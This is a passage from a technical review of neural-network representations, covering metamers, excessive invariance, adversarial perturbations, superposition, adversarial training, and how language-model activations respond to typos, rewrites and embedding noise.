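If many invariances are accidental, an image that matches a reference in several networks at once should look more like the reference than one that matches it in a single network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They searched for such images, called metamers, by switching between networks every ten steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, and checked whether about 25 other networks assigned the metamers the expected class.

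Metamers from four convolutional networks stayed recognisable even at the late layers, but those from four standard transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. The paper reports average recognition of 42% for late layers, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments.

Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to human vision, but they report no tests with human viewers. Part of the improvement could also be because matching four networks fixes many more numbers than matching one, which leaves the image less freedom to differ from the reference. Repeating the experiment with four copies of one architecture, trained from different starting weights, would help separate the two explanations.

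In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (November 2026), Ono, Yamashita and colleagues compared 80 image networks from 15 architecture families. They used each network to predict people's brain responses, then made metamers, different images that preserved the predictions of one whole family. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical squared difference between the predictions for two unrelated images, the average error was 0.09 within the same family and 0.41 in other families. Preserving one family's predictions only partly preserved those of other families. These errors measure differences in predicted brain responses, so hidden-layer activations may have differed more.

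### Metamers in graph networks

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took six architectures and searched for new node features that gave the same first-layer activations as the original features. With one standard network on the citation dataset Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the originals, but 96% of nodes kept their predicted label.

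Much of this invariance follows from the size of the layer. A layer with fewer units than inputs cannot respond to changes in some input directions. With 1,000 features and 64 units per node, there are at least 936 such directions per node even before training, so these metamers are weak evidence about what the networks learned. Consistent with this, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units reduced the excess invariance.

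Xu and colleagues also tried changing the links between nodes in the input graphs for two of the architectures. The search ended with graphs almost identical to the originals, yet only about 80% of the predicted labels matched. They conclude that metamers of this kind do not exist for these models. That conclusion is too strong. Links are either present or absent, which makes a gradient-based search harder, so the search may have missed them.

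### Excessive invariance

An invariance is harmful if it covers changes that alter the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest.

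In one experiment, an invertible network was run backwards on the class scores from one image and the remaining outputs from another. The resulting image had exactly the first image's scores but looked like the second. Nearly any image could be given the scores of any other this way. A gradient-based search produced similar, approximate results for a ResNet-152, so the problem is not limited to invertible networks.

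In these experiments, only the class scores stay the same, although the paper says the hidden activations do. Some metamers (different images with the same scores) must exist, since 1,000 scores cannot determine an image with 150,528 values. The more informative result is that a second classifier, trained only on the numbers the original one ignored, identified the class even better than the original did.

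Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using all the evidence about them. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of test images that lacked the extra pixel. It had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the shape of the digit. The invertible network's error rate was 57%, which fell to 35% with a modified loss that penalized leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers.

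Defences against adversarial perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand all small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that altered the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such changes even within the range where a model's prediction was provably constant. People assigned the changed images to a different class, so the model's unchanged prediction was wrong. These findings are compatible with the benefit of adversarial training for metamers, because the training can remove accidental invariances to noise while adding an invariance to small but meaningful edits.

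### Are metamers too unnatural to matter?

Training on photographs does not require a network to distinguish a dog from a pattern of noise that no camera would record. Many different functions fit the same photographs, and a search for metamers that starts from noise is likely to end at an image on which those functions disagree. Feather and colleagues accept much of this objection, and say it is unsurprising that systems with similar performance on natural inputs respond differently to other inputs. But they reply that the mismatch with human perception is not inevitable, because adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made metamers more recognisable to people. Requiring smoother images during the search also helped, but less than adversarial training did.

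The objection is right that metamers do not predict how a network will perform on ordinary or even unusual photographs. In the 2023 study, the recognisability of a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with its accuracy on corrupted images. The objection is less convincing against claims that a network represents images as people do, because people have not trained on these noise patterns either, and they easily tell them apart from a picture of a dog.

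It also does not apply to all the evidence for excessive invariance. The test digits without the extra pixel were ordinary handwritten digits, and the edits that Tramèr and colleagues used were small. In both cases, the networks ignored differences that mattered for the task they had learned.

People may have accidental invariances too, but nobody can search for them in the same way, because the search requires access to activations and weights. Feather and colleagues also suggest that the brain may not build invariant representations at all. It could represent a word and the speaker's voice along separate directions, so that a later stage could read out the word while the brain keeps the information about the voice. A network that worked this way could recognise the word in any voice, but recordings of it in different voices would not be metamers.

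## Why can an imperceptible change move a representation a long way?

A change too small to see can move an image's representation most of the way to that of an unrelated image, which is the opposite of what happens with metamers. Researchers find these changes, called adversarial perturbations, by search. There are three main explanations for why they exist, and good evidence that each accounts for part of the effect.

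### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet, the changes were invisible. Other networks, including some trained on different images, often misclassified the same altered images, so the effect did not depend on a single training run.

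Random noise was far less harmful than perturbations found by search. On MNIST, perturbations found by search reduced a network's accuracy to zero with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for where the instability could arise by calculating a kind of Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer could enlarge a difference between two inputs. The bounds ranged from a factor of 2.75 in the first layer to 11, so even the first layer might enlarge a small difference. They warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial perturbations exist, although small enough bounds would rule them out.

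### Making one image look like another inside the network

The 2013 search aimed at the class label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the hidden activations instead. They chose a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for an image x that minimised

‖h(x) − h(guide)‖²,

while keeping every pixel value within a small limit of the source.

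The experiments mostly used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and a late layer with 4,096 activations. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the altured image still looked like the source, but its representation was on average only 12% as far from the guide's as the source's was. In an early convolutional layer, the same limit reduced the distance only to 66% of its original value. In a test of 100 source and guide pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and it gave it the guide's class 95 times.

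These perturbations are hard to see, but they can change every pixel, so they are not tiny in Euclidean distance. A change of 10 in a pixel value is about 4% of the pixel range. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by a third of the range at each pixel value, the perturbation is up to 12% as long as the distance between them. The representation moves at least 88% of the distance between the two photographs' representations. Relative to these distances, the network magnifies the change by a factor of about seven or more.

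The search worked almost as well on untrained networks. With random orthonormal weights, the distance again fell to 12%, and with ordinary random weights it fell to 26%. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible. A possible reason is that random ReLU networks, as described earlier, can make clearly different inputs more alike without shrinking tiny differences, so a small perturbation has less distance to cover. However, the search often failed on handwritten digits unless the perturbation was large enough for traces of the guide to show.

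### Why random noise does much less

Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of m or −m. If every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the unit's activation, the activation rises by εmn. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the activation typically moves by only εm√n. A change chosen to raise the activation therefore moves it √n times as far as noise of the same size, which is about 388 times as far for a colour image with 150,528 values.

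The same reasoning applies to the distance from a decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) compares the shortest step that changes a label with the shortest one that does so along a random direction, or within a random set of directions. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r in a space of d dimensions, a step along a random direction typically has to be about r√d long. The best step combining s random directions is about r√(d/s) long. With 1,500 random directions out of 150,000, that is only about ten times the shortest possible step. A search can therefore succeed with a fairly short step without finding the single worst direction, though it still has to choose among many.

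Random and adversarial changes also have different effects when used in training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network on MNIST that misclassified 89.4% of test digits after adversarial perturbations of 0.25 per pixel. Training on digits with random changes of the same size per pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial perturbations lowered it to 17.9%.

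### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exist because networks are too linear. In a linear unit, thousands of input changes, each too small to matter alone, can add up to a large change in the output, as in the sum εmn above. Many networks are close to linear over small distances, partly because designers choose units such as the ReLU to make training easier.

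This suggested a fast way to find perturbations. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then change every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

δ = ε · sign(∇loss).

With ε = 0.25, this single step caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of MNIST test digits and the nonlinear network to misclassify 89.4%. The method would not work this well if the gradient changed completely over such a step.

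The effect of a coordinated change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, only if the weights stay the same size. Under common initialisation schemes, weights shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the effect grows roughly as √n, which can still be large. With 150,528 inputs and weights of size 1/√n, a coordinated change of 0.01 per input moves the unit by 3.9, while random changes of 0.01 typically move it by 0.01.

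Linearity is less able to explain how far a whole representation can move. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, h(x) + Jδ, and repeated their search. The resulting images' representations stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide's, whereas searching the real network reduced the distance to 12%. The Jacobian must therefore change considerably during the search. Matching the guide is a harder test of linearity than misclassification, because the search has to match 4,096 activations rather than raise one class score above another. The linear account may explain many misclassifications but be incomplete for hidden layers. It also doesn't explain why training makes a network sensitive to particular patterns.

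### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns really do help to predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y f(x)] is positive, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation:

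E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a feature f is 1 for every ordinary photograph of a dog and −1 for every ordinary photograph of a cat, but an imperceptible change to the photograph can shift f by 2, enough to turn one value into the other. The feature still predicts the class perfectly on ordinary photographs, so standard training gives a network no reason to avoid it.

To test this, the researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. An image might still look like a cat but carry the label "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

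| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled with a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled by a fixed rule, such as every cat becoming a dog | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The last row is the most convincing, because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class. The new network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same predictive patterns, which helps explain why perturbations transfer. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also more vulnerable to perturbations made for the original network.

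Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and noted that some adversarial perturbations contain nothing a new network can use to learn the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

Researchers also dispute how useful the invisible features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set using one method that needs labels and three that don't, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained after training on ordinary images. Across the four methods, the lowest ratio for CIFAR-10 was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust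 ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their result supports this, but it does not show that the features fail to predict the class. They extracted the features from a network trained with labels, so networks trained in other ways may rely on different ones. Such features may also be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with robust features and may be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest.

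### Interference between features in superposition

The third explanation is the overlap between the directions of features in superposition, described earlier. If h is the sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and scaled by a strength aᵢ, the reading of feature j is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum is usually small. A search can find inputs that make many small terms add up.

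Suppose a hundred mutually orthogonal features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.05. The target's reading rises by

100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5,

although the target is no more present than before. Each feature contributes only 0.005, which a unit with a slightly negative bias could filter out on its own. The total is a hundred times larger.

However, the combined push on the activations has a length of √(100 × 0.05²), which is also 0.5. The push points exactly along the target's direction, so the activations change as they would if the target had risen by 0.5. Overlap therefore explains a false reading but not, by itself, amplification. For an imperceptible input change to produce this push, something must also enlarge the change before it reaches the activations.

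Packing in extra features can provide some of that stretch. If each of the hundred features has its own input coordinate, an input step of 0.5 moves the activations by 0.5. Adding the target with its own coordinate raises the layer's largest singular value from 1 to √2, so the same step can move the activations by 0.71. More generally, if a linear layer gives each of M inputs a direction of length 1 in a space of m dimensions, its squared singular values add up to M. Their average over the m dimensions is M/m, the number of features per dimension. With five features per dimension, a typical singular value is about √5, or 2.2.

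### Tests in small models

In their toy models of 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that when features are rarely active, a network learns to store more of them than it has hidden units, which is called superposition. The paper perturbed inputs by up to 10% of their average length and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Gradient searches for harmful perturbations often failed because most ReLU units were off and had zero gradients, so the paper calculated the best perturbation for each feature directly from WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

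In this study, the number of features per dimension is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. W is the Jacobian of the hidden layer, so this number is also the layer's average squared singular value. The result is consistent with interference, but some of the rise may therefore come from the hidden layer's greater sensitivity. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial perturbations in practice.

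In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data with different numbers of active features and again found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. The one clear dip in vulnerability occurred when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

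They then tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in the standard model as in the adversarially trained one. In the 2022 toy models, adversarial training also reduced superposition, but superposition disappeared completely only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input.

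Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper that first appeared in October 2025, used a task in which the correct answer is known even after a perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network is linear, with matrices W_e and W_d, and squeezes the evidence through a narrow hidden layer. If w_j and w_k are the rows of W_d for classes j and k, the perturbation that most favours k over j is proportional to

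W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The researchers compared the perturbations this formula predicts with those found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This close match is unsurprising and would hold without superposition too, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

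A better test gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then kept the classes orthogonal. None of 1,000 attempts changed its prediction without also changing the correct answer, so superposition was the cause in this task.

The experiment also suggests that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations made for one network worked on another. When the inputs were correlated in a pattern that linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of perturbations transferred. The 5% result shows that superposition alone does not guarantee transfer.

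### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how a perturbation would change the scores of unrelated classes, then compared these predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Without this layer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

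These correlations show that overlap affects which scores move together, but not that overlap made the network vulnerable. Perturbations still succeeded when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, even though the class directions overlapped much less. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, which fits their results.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the hidden-layer activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, where nobody can count the true features. With the same number of active features, the SAEs rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as evidence of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. However, adversarial training may concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild.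 It is also unclear which architecture they used, because the paper calls it a ResNet18 but gives the layer sizes of the larger ResNet-50.

In the last stage of the network, the average number of active SAE features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The increase under PGD is what we would expect from interference, although an SAE may also activate more features because perturbed activations are unlike the ones it was trained on.

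A broader test is harder to reconcile with the superposition account. If vulnerability came mainly from superposition, adversarial training should always reduce the number of features a network stores. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this in networks ranging from a single layer to a ResNet-18. As networks became larger, adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. A large network may have room to add robust features without giving up others.

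The three explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, predictive features explain why training makes a network sensitive to some of them, and superposition explains how a change in some features can look like a change in another. Accounts based only on learned features do not easily explain Sabour and colleagues' results with random-weight networks, which had no learned features.

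### What adversarial training does to a representation

Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. This discourages the network from using any feature that a small perturbation can reverse, even if that feature is highly predictive.

Ilyas and colleagues work this out exactly for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best standard classifier has an input gradient proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. If μ = (1, 0.2) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 0.01, the gradient is proportional to (1, 20). The classifier relies mostly on the second coordinate because the classes differ only slightly there but the noise is even smaller. A small change to that coordinate can easily reverse the prediction.

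In their solution, adversarial training replaces Σ with

Σ/2 + cI + √(cΣ + Σ²/4),

where c grows with the size of the allowed perturbation. With c = 0.1, the gradient becomes proportional to (1, 1.7). Its angle to the line between the two class centres falls from 76 to 49 degrees. A step along the gradient now looks more like a step from one class towards the other. This offers an explanation for why the input gradients of adversarially trained image networks often show recognisable shapes, although the proof covers only the Gaussian problem.

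Hidden layers change in a similar way. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until its representation in the last hidden layer matched that of a chosen training image. The result still looked mostly like the starting image when they used a standard network, but with an adversarially trained network, the features people can see had to change too. This agrees with the finding that adversarially trained networks have more recognisable metamers.

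New networks trained in the standard way on the images from the robust network were also fairly robust. Li and colleagues found that this robustness was limited under stronger attacks and mostly disappeared when they trained networks without labels. Removing non-robust features from the images is therefore not enough to produce a robust representation.

Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret in some respects. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the first-layer weights of their MNIST network became more localised and easier to read, and the SAE results suggest that later layers may be easier to break into features. But researchers can have a clearer gradient and still not understand how the network reaches its answer. Adversarial training also changes which features a network uses, so studying the robust version may reveal little about the standard one. As Ilyas and colleagues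 point out, if a standard network relies on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that shows only familiar shapes omits part of what the network has learned.

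## How do a language model's activations respond to typos, swapped words and rewrites?

Text can't change by an infinitesimal amount, and even a one-letter edit usually changes the token embeddings abruptly. An edit can also change the number of tokens. If a misspelling turns a one-token word into three tokens, every later word shifts two positions, so comparing activations at position 40 before and after the edit means comparing two different words.

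The number of changed characters is also a poor guide to the change in meaning. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Researchers therefore have no agreed measure of edit size to divide the change in activation by.

Researchers test small changes to a model's input in two ways. The first is to add random noise to the token embeddings. This keeps the number and order of tokens, and researchers can make the noise as small as they like. However, the resulting vectors rarely match any real token, and noise that is small in each number can add up to a large change. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each number has a length of about 6.4. The second is to make real edits and compare activations only at matching positions, such as the last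 token of the prompt. This measures the response to text that people might write, but only for the edits tested.

### One letter can change several tokens

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how edits disturb the token sequence, using five families of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Replacing one character had the same effect as 2.7 to 3.7 single-token edits, while deleting a whole word had the same effect as 1.0 to 1.7. When they corrupted 10% of the characters or 10% of the words, the gap widened to a factor of 6 to 10, partly because a text has several times more characters than words.

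They then tested nine models that turn a sentence into a single vector, scoring each by how well the similarity of two vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. When 10% of the words were removed, the models kept 87% to 89% of their original score. When 10% of the characters were randomly replaced, they kept only 51% to 63%. A model that reads one character at a time, so that a typo cannot split a word, kept 70%, compared with 49% to 55% for three ordinary models trained the same way. This supports tokenization as a cause, although the evidence comes from only one character-level model. The scores measure how useful the vectors are, not how far they moved.

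For the same number of token edits, word edits moved the representation about three times as far as character edits, so the number of disturbed tokens explains only part of the difference. Word edits probably have a larger effect because deleting a word removes information, whereas a model can often recover the intended word from a misspelling. Tao and colleagues also tested 18 large language models, but measured only their next-token predictions.

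A text's tokens can change while the text stays the same. A tokenizer always splits a text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits, such as "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B the same programming prompts with usual and unusual splits and compared the activations at the last token. In most layers, the average difference shrank during training but did not disappear. The model had therefore partly learned that different splits spell the same text, although it was trained only on the usual ones. Differences caused by typos also shrank without disappearing.

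In the last layer measured, the average difference grew during training for both kinds of change. That layer only normalises the output of the one before it, so the growth comes from rescaling the vector, not from further processing of the text.

A model can also recognise a text and still respond badly to it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that both base models and models trained to follow instructions recognised the meaning of text split into tokens in unusual ways, but only the instruction-trained models continued the text fluently. A model also need not ignore an error to recover the meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that responded more strongly when a prompt contained 16 typos than when it contained one.

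### Six kinds of corruption, layer by layer

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues compared six kinds of edit on 300 Wikipedia passages. They inserted random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words or synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within one stretch of text. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and used CKA, described earlier, to measure the similarity of clean and edited activations at each layer of the smallest GPT-2. They first removed the five dimensions with the most variance, because a few extreme dimensions can dominate the score.

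Similarity generally fell as the researchers edited more of the text. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed comparatively high for shuffling. But Chan and colleagues warn that this ranking may be misleading. CKA requires two tables of activations of the same size, so they cut every text to 128 tokens, but this does not line up the words. If a typo near the start adds one token, almost every later word is paired with its neighbour, and the score would fall even if the model represented every word as before. Typos, random characters, word swaps and synonyms can cause this problem, while token replacement and shuffling keep the token count fixed.

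Two other features of the design complicate the ranking. First, percentages aren't comparable across types of edit, since replacing 5% of characters changes about 23% of five-letter words. Second, a token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so activations before the first edit cannot change. If a shuffled stretch covers 30% of a text and is equally likely to fall anywhere, about 35% of the text comes before it on average. Random replacements spread over the whole text leave almost no text before the first edit. Part of the high similarity under shuffling may therefore come from where the edits fall.

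The researchers also estimated the local dimension of the activations, meaning the number of independent directions in which nearby activations spread out. For each token's activation vector, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, r₂, by the distance to its nearest, r₁. The estimate for N tokens is

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

The local dimension of activations can be estimated from the ratio of the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. A typical ratio of 1.65 gives a dimension of about 2, and a ratio of 1.105 gives about 10. The estimate does not require matching words between two texts, though it still depends on which tokens each text contains. Heavy character noise and typos lowered the local dimension in GPT-2's early layers, possibly because they break different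 words into the same few fragments. Random token replacement raised it the most.

The best-controlled comparison edited the same positions in GPT-2's input and varied only the replacement tokens. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, tokens chosen using the model's gradients lowered CKA and raised the local dimension more than random tokens did. The average prediction loss was 3.9 on clean text, 8.5 with random replacements and 11.0 with gradient-chosen ones. The response therefore depends on which replacement tokens are used, even when the number, type and positions of the edits are the same.

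### Large shifts that leave the answer unchanged

A rewrite can change a model's activations a lot without changing its answer. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when rewrites do change the answer. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and six published rewrites of each. Some rewrites rearranged sentences and others added misleading details. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording.

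They then tried to predict which rewrites would cause an error, using three numbers. The clean margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score on the original question. The incoming shift is the distance between the activations for the original and the rewrite, measured at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer. The local gain is the same distance measured a few layers later, divided by the incoming shift.

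| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions answered correctly | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites of those questions | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Rewrites answered wrongly | 193 | 185 |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three numbers | 0.953 | 0.910 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Hu and colleagues tested the predictor on questions and kinds of rewrite that it had not been fitted to. However, they chose layers 52 to 54 of Qwen's 64 by scanning the same set of questions, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

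The size of the shift contains information beyond how hard the question is. For 92 questions, Qwen answered some rewrites correctly and others wrongly, even though all rewrites of the same question had the same clean margin. In pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite of the same question, the failed rewrite had the larger incoming shift 68% of the time and the larger gain 78% of the time.

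The predictor did less well on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. The three numbers together had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the clean margin alone. The predictor also predicted errors on 10% of the rewrites, but Qwen made errors on only 2.5% (15 of 604). With so few errors, the difference in AUROC is uncertain, but these results don't support the claim that the three numbers always predict better than the margin.

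Some of the MMLU rewrites may also have changed the question itself. An AI-assisted check of 600 MMLU rewrites rejected every example from three of the six kinds of rewrite. The AUROC was still 0.953 among the Qwen rewrites that passed, so altered questions probably do not explain the result.

The effect of a shift in activations on the model's answer depends on the shift's direction as well as its size. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 points, and the lead changes by 1 point for each unit of movement along a single direction. A shift of length 10 at right angles to that direction leaves the lead at 2, but a shift of length 3 along it can reduce the lead to −1, so that the model gives the wrong answer.

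Hu and colleagues changed Qwen's activations directly in 72 cases where a rewrite had caused an error. Moving the last token's activations at layer 54 halfway back to their values for the original question corrected 51% of the answers, while random changes of the same length corrected 3%. The direction that corrected the answer was different for each question, and it may also depend on how the answers are laid out. In a later experiment on ReClor, they put the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order and none did in all four.

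Hu and colleagues had first tried a simpler method, using the gradient of the answer margin at a middle layer of Qwen to predict the effect of the shift. Its AUROC was only 0.683, well below that of the clean margin alone. A rewrite changes the activations too much for the gradient at one point to predict its effect well.

### Changes of format do not average out

Because a neural network is nonlinear, many small, meaningless edits can change an activation's average even when the changes they make to its inputs average zero. For example, the unit from the beginning that compares two numbers outputs 0.9999 when its inputs differ by 0.5. Raising the first input by 0.6 leaves the output at about 1, but lowering it by 0.6 takes the output to −0.76. The two changes to the input average zero, but the average output falls from 0.9999 to 0.12.

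Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues argue in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (May 2026) that such average shifts are a major reason why harmless edits lower accuracy. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 edited versions of each example. Some edits changed the layout of the prompt, and others added typos, markup or invisible characters.

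Layout changes lowered accuracy by an average of 17% to 26%, depending on the model, and text edits lowered it by 3% to 27%. These figures overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the edits lowered accuracy. They then estimated the shift in the class scores and subtracted it. For layout changes, this recovered an average of 93% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 68% in Olmo, but only 20% in Llama, where the results varied widely between tasks. Subtracting the shift also lowered accuracy on unedited prompts, by 3% to 5% for the layout correction and up to 16% for the text correction.

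Most of this evidence concerns the model's output. In a smaller test on Qwen, Zhou and colleagues identified the directions in which text edits most consistently moved the last token's hidden activations, then corrected the shift along those directions. Doing this at layer 8 recovered 69% of the accuracy lost on a set of school mathematics problems, but doing it at layer 32 made accuracy worse. The edits therefore seem to cause a consistent shift in the hidden layers too, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

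### Using embedding noise to find false answers

Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time, so neither their confidence nor their consistency exposes the error. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, suggest that such answers come from brittle memorisation and should be more sensitive to noise than real knowledge is. They add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a question, but they do not measure the change in activations. They compute g, the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, with and without the noise. The score is

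‖g_clean‖ · (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy)).

A high score means the gradient is long and its direction changes a lot under noise. On three models and four sets of questions, the score separated right from wrong answers better than all six baselines in every case. Four of the baselines use the model's stated or measured uncertainty, and two use the geometry of its hidden states. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the score's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the best baseline.

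The researchers also ran a test limited to questions that a model answered consistently, using two models and three sets of questions. The new score was again the best in all six combinations, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78. It beat the best baseline by as much as 0.12 and as little as less than 0.01.

It is less clear that sensitivity to noise is responsible. The first factor in the score, the length of the clean gradient, does not depend on the noise. It tends to be small when the model assigns its own answer a probability close to 1, so it partly measures confidence. The size of the noise had no consistent effect. Liew and colleagues varied it a thousandfold and report fluctuations of less than 2%, but for Llama-2-7B on one set of questions the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, with the highest value at the largest noise. A measurement of local curvature should require the noise to be small.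 Liew and colleagues also acknowledge that the score may flag true but rarely mentioned facts, which a model may have had to memorise.

### Do interpretable features survive rewording?

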